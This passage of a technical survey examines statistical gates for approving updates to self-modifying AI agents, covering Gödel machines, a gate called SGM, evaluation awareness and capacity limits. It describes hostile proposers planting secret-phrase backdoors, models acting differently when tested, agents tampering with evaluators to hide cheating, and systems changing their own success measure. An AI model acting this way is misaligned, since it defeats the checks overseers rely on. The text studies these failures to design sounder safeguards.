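Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit data with simulated applicants, who could make themselves look less risky when this would get them automatic approval. The risk limit was 30%, each step used 2,000 cases, and the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method kept the risk within the limit when τ was at least 1.38, and also for some smaller values. The experiment used an approximate sampling margin, so it did not test the finite-sample guarantee directly. The applicants' responses were also programmed, which made the sensitivity much easier to find than it would be with real applicants.

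A team can extend the finite-sample, high-probability methods to a series of updates by dividing the total allowed probability of error among them. This does not work for guarantees on average loss, because keeping the average within the limit does not bound the probability that a particular version exceeds it.

| Method | What the team must know about the shift | Type of guarantee | Sample size | What one guarantee covers |
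|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised test with a confidence sequence | that the groups do not affect each other and the world responds as it would to a full release | high-probability | finite | one candidate, at every moment |
| Off-policy confidence sequence | both versions' action probabilities | high-probability | finite | one candidate, at every moment |
| Permutation weights | the relative probability of every order of the cases | average | finite, with exact weights | one round |
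| Conformal policy control | all versions' action probabilities, and one safe version | average | finite, with exact weights | one update |
| Method of Guo and colleagues | all versions' action probabilities, and one safe version | high-probability | asymptotic | one update |
| Retraining under performativity | that the sensitivity is below γ/β | convergence only, no limit on risk | assumes unlimited data in each round | all rounds |
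| Performative risk control | an upper limit on the sensitivity | high-probability | finite | all threshold changes for one model |

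## When a system writes its own updates

An agent that edits its own prompts or code chooses every candidate update, and it may also be able to influence the test. The strictest rule allows a change only after the agent has proved mathematically that the change is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that follows this rule.

### Proof before change

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever its designer knows about the environment. The axioms define a utility u, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of the form

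u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the present program might still discover. If waiting for a better rewrite had higher expected utility, the statement would be false, and consistent axioms that describe the machine correctly would not prove it. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem therefore states that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for an alternative. The same comparison lets the machine rewrite its proof searcher safely, because a worse searcher would find fewer good rewrites later, which would lower the left-hand side.

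The machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. Some have no proof, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that take more time or memory to find than the machine has. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the world, and then a valid proof doesn't guarantee anything about how a change will perform in real use.

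The axioms can include probabilities, so they can account for randomness. The practical difficulty, as Wu and colleagues point out, is finding a precise enough model of changes to a complex learning system, and then a proof. For example, nobody can write down axioms that imply a new system prompt will make a language model handle refunds better.

### What statistical evidence gives up

SGM, the statistical gate of Wu and colleagues, needs no model of the environment, but its conclusions can be wrong with probability up to δ. Scrivens calls a gate sound if every change it accepts is safe. A gate that requires proofs is sound if its axioms are true, while a gate that relies on samples normally has some chance of error.

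A bigger loss is that the statistical test compares only the present risk of two versions, whereas the proof compares everything that would follow from switching or waiting. Suppose an edit lengthens an agent's prompt and cuts its error rate from 10% to 9%, but leaves no room for a later edit that would have cut it to 5%. With enough cases, a statistical gate would correctly approve the first edit, while a Gödel machine with the right axioms would wait. SGM also does not guarantee that the system will ever find an improvement, or that its final version will be the best available.

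### What a hostile proposer can do

SGM's lifetime guarantee depends on several premises that a self-modifying system could violate. The table shows which ones a proposer can violate just by choosing its proposals badly or maliciously.

| Premise | Can proposals alone break it? | What an approval shows if the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| The test data are fresh | no, if the proposer cannot see or influence them in advance | nothing reliable |
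| The candidate stays frozen during the test | yes, if a candidate may change itself while running | some version of it was better at some point |
| The tested version is the one deployed | no, unless the proposer can also alter the release | the tested version was better |
| The candidate behaves in tests as in use | yes | the candidate was better in tests |
| The measure of success stays fixed | yes, if a proposal may change the measure | each update was better by its own measure |
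| The evaluator and the budget record are out of reach | yes, if a candidate can reach them while running | nothing |

In the first row, the proposer tries to get a bad version approved and has access to the gate's code, its error budget and all past results. After the proposer submits a candidate, the gate draws new cases at random. The proposer could not have tailored the candidate to these cases, so the test remains valid, and an adversarial proposer alone does not break the guarantee.

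The proposer can still do other damage. Useless proposals use up the error budget, so a real improvement that comes after 99 of them must meet a threshold of 202,000 instead of 40. The proposer can also look for harm that the test cases don't reveal. For example, a candidate might answer 1% more requests correctly but obey any message that contains a secret phrase. If no customer uses the phrase, the candidate's risk is lower and the approval is correct. The harm begins when an accomplice starts sending the phrase, because the cases then differ from those tested. Even if one request in 100,000 already contained the phrase, a test on 1,000 requests would have only a 1% chance of including one.

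### Testing the version that will run

Agents with a memory can break the second premise without hostile intent. Suppose a candidate saves notes after every case. The first notes help, and it wins 70% of the first 50 disagreements. Later notes clutter its memory, and its win rate falls to 40%. With a stake of 0.3, the gambler's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 39 disagreements, so the gate approves the candidate while it is still doing well. After deployment, the notes keep accumulating, and the candidate soon does worse than the version it replaced. The team can avoid this by restoring the same memory before every case, both in testing and after deployment.

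If the agent is supposed to keep learning, the team has to test the learning process itself. Wu and colleagues distinguish approving a checkpoint (a saved state of a trained model) from approving a training procedure. Each new case counts as one observation when the team tests a checkpoint, but testing a procedure requires a new training run of both the old and new procedures for each observation.

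Suppose a new training procedure produces models that average 80% accuracy, and one of them happens to reach 83%. The current model has 81%. A test on fresh cases will correctly approve the 83% model. But if the team retrains before release, perhaps to include last month's data, the released model will on average be one percentage point less accurate than the current one. Testing the first model on more cases would not reveal this, because all the results would still come from a single training run.

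The version released must be exactly the one the gate tested. The incumbent in the test must also be the version in use, since almost any candidate can beat an outdated one. Wu and colleagues suggest checking both with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. It cannot detect changes outside the file, such as an update to a language model that the agent relies on but another company hosts and may alter at any time.

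### Versions that recognize tests

A version that behaves differently when tested breaks the guarantee even if everything else works. Suppose the incumbent errs on 10% of cases everywhere, while a candidate errs on 5% in tests and 20% in use. Then Δ is −5 points in tests but +10 in use.

The e-value in this example is valid but concerns the wrong quantity, which is performance in tests. It measures evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is no better *in tests*, and that hypothesis is false. If the versions differ on 11% of test cases and the candidate wins 8 of every 11 of these, then with a stake of 0.2 the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 380 cases and 202,000 after about 1,550. Collecting more data or setting a smaller error budget would not stop the approval.

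Real models recognize tests imperfectly, which makes the distortion smaller. Let t be the probability that a version recognizes a test, and f the probability that it mistakes real use for a test. If its risk is g when it takes a case for a test and b when it does not, then

risk in use − risk in tests = (t − f)(b − g).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it served a practical purpose. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored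 higher than their company's older ones, so later models can probably do better still.

If a model's scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, t − f can be at most 0.38 with an AUROC of 0.76, and at most 0.61 with an AUROC of 0.89. When b − g is 15 points, tests could understate the risk by about 6 points in the first case and 9 in the second. These figures are more like ceilings than estimates, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks.

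Some models consider unprompted whether they are being evaluated, according to 2025 results summarized by Li and colleagues. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In a benchmark by Needham and colleagues, models distinguished evaluations from real use with AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks.

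There is less evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test than that they can recognize one. Several groups have altered the internal signals that represent test awareness, and Li and colleagues report that this changed models' safety-related behavior. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models not to withhold or distort information. In tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognizing tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

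A gate's comparison is wrong when the gap between performance in tests and in use differs between the two versions. If the incumbent and the candidate both look 6 points better in tests than they are, the errors cancel and the measured Δ is right. If the candidate looks 9 points better and the incumbent 6, the measured Δ is 3 points too favorable. Since newer models tend to recognize tests more reliably, the error may often favor the candidate. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a gate that selects on test results favors any candidate that does better in tests than in use, and a long search may find one.

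A model's written answers are not a reliable check on whether it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple measurement of each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But of the 3,000 answers to test prompts collected from each model, at least 93.9% contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal measurement also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The two sets of prompts differed in style as well as purpose, so part of the internal signal may reflect style.

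A model's frequent remarks about being tested are still a useful warning. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

The best remedy is to make the test part of real use, as a canary test does. The candidate could still behave well for a week and then change, so monitoring has to continue after release. Replaying old conversations is less convincing, because they may contain traces of the version that took part in them. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use than those written by GPT and Gemini models, and the difference remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages.

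### A fixed measure of success

SGM's approvals add up to steady improvement only if all the tests use the same loss. Suppose a system starts with 80% accuracy and 80% customer satisfaction. A gate that measures accuracy approves an update that raises accuracy to 82% but lowers satisfaction to 70%. The system then proposes satisfaction as the new measure, and the gate approves an update that raises satisfaction to 72% but lowers accuracy to 72%. Each approval is correct by the measure used at the time, but accuracy and satisfaction both end up 8 points lower than they started.

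Small changes to the scoring can also change which system appears better. Suppose a candidate scores 0.1 higher than the incumbent on 90% of cases and 1 lower on the rest, making it 0.01 worse on average. If the evaluator clips the scores so that the difference on any one case is at most 0.5, the candidate appears 0.04 better. Wu and colleagues warn that a test on clipped scores supports conclusions only about those scores.

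Teams sometimes have a good reason to change the measure, such as finding a kind of harm that it missed. They should then compare the incumbent with earlier versions on the new measure, because the old approvals applied only to the old one.

### The protected verification layer

Wu and colleagues allow a self-modifying system to change its model, training procedure and task code, but not its protected verification layer. This layer consists of the evaluator, the access to test data, the program that runs the statistical test, and the record of the error budget. Their theorem assumes that the layer follows its declared rules.

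Before a test begins, the layer freezes both versions and the scoring rule and permanently records the level α_k. It reveals results only after these steps, and it installs the candidate only if the evidence is sufficient and the files match. If candidates could crash the gate and reset the count of tests to 1, forty useless ones could each have a 2.5% chance of approval, and the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 64%.

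OpenAI found that in July 2026 some of its agents tampered with company systems and targeted the automated systems that evaluated them in order to hide cheating, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*. No statistical method can correct for falsified results, so keeping the results genuine depends entirely on computer security.

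The protected layer is also the clearest difference from a Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own proof searcher. A statistical gate cannot easily approve its own replacement. With δ = 0.05, the hundredth test has a level of about 5 in a million. Showing by simulation that a new gate's error rate is that low would require testing about 600,000 useless candidates with no false approvals, and the result would cover only the kinds of candidates simulated. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument for any change to the layer.

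### SEA and its missing gate

Sengupta's system, SEA, applies these ideas to coding agents. An adjustable component chooses among short strategy instructions, such as to explore broadly or start editing early. The system can also edit the harness around the language model, but it never changes the model. Five controllers outside the agent decide which changes to keep.

One controller is an edit gate based on SGM. It runs the old and new harness on the same tasks with matching random seeds and computes a lower confidence bound on the gain in score. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit may change the data used to judge the agent, and accepts the edit if the result is at or above a small negative tolerance. Because this tolerance can admit edits that slightly lower the score, the gate does not rule out bio-creep, in which small losses add up over many updates.

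Sengupta states that the safety of the whole loop is unproved. Each statistical component comes from a published result, but those results assume data and evaluators that do not depend on the learner. In SEA, the agent generates its own data and proposes its own edits. The allowance also requires a known limit on how strongly an edit can change the data, and the system cannot estimate that limit with a guarantee. The gate may still work, since a bound can hold even when its proof does not apply, but nobody can rely on the bound.

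The published scores do not test the gate either. Sengupta left it out of the full coding runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other controllers combined. The gains of four and five solved problems mentioned earlier therefore came from a system without the gate.

In a separate run with the gate as the only active controller, the agent solved 36 of the 52 problems, more than in any other run with that model. But the gate had accepted no edits, so the agent was running the same configuration that had solved 29 in the control run. This seven-problem difference between two runs of the same configuration is larger than either of the gains attributed to the full system.

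SEA protects its final measurement by using the official tests only at the end. Until then, the agent guides its work with tests it writes from the description of a software bug, keeping only those that fail on the unrepaired code. This lets a system build its own tools for finding improvements without letting it decide whether it has succeeded.

### When learning itself can fail

A system that rewrites itself may also change what it can learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that chooses a predictor from a family and may also enlarge the family. They ask when the learner keeps a distribution-free guarantee, meaning that some fixed number of training cases is enough to get close to the best predictor in the family, whatever distribution the cases come from.

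The answer depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases to which the family's predictors can give every possible combination of yes/no labels. For example, the family that classifies numbers by whether a polynomial of degree d is positive or negative has VC dimension d + 1. With 20 different training numbers, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence of accuracy on new cases. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit will eventually reach that point.

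Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the system modifies itself if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has bounded capacity. Limiting each family of predictors separately is not enough, because many small families can combine into one with unbounded capacity. If the whole set has bounded capacity, a standard theorem implies that with enough cases every predictor's measured risk is close to its true risk. If not, then for any number of training cases, the learner fails on some distribution.

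They turn this into a rule called Two-Gate. An update must stay within a family of capacity at most K, fixed in advance, and must lower the measured risk on n validation cases by at least 2v + τ. Here τ is the required true improvement and v is a margin of about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n),

up to a constant factor. The system may reuse the same validation cases for every update, because the margin covers all the predictors in the family at once. Each approved update lowers the true risk by at least τ, so a system that starts at a risk of 10% and could at best reach 2% can make at most eight updates when τ is one point.

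The margin is large. With K = 100, 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, v is about 10 points, so the measured risk has to fall by more than 20 points. Large neural networks have far greater capacity than this, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they often do much better than worst-case theory predicts. The system also has to be prevented from changing the rule, because it might otherwise raise K or weaken the gate.

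Testing one frozen candidate on fresh data requires no limit on capacity. The candidate is chosen before the gate draws the cases, so the bound only has to hold for that one predictor, not for every other one the system might have proposed. Even if a candidate has memorized its training set, its score on new cases is unbiased. If two versions disagree on 5% of cases, 10,000 fresh ones are enough to detect an improvement of about 1.2 points with 80% power, even at the strict level used for the hundredth test. However, each candidate needs a new set of cases.

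The two results are compatible because one concerns the proposer and the other concerns the gate. A proposer with unlimited capacity can start to fit noise in its training data and offer candidates that do no better on new cases. A gate with fresh data will reject nearly all of these, so the system will probably stop improving rather than get worse.
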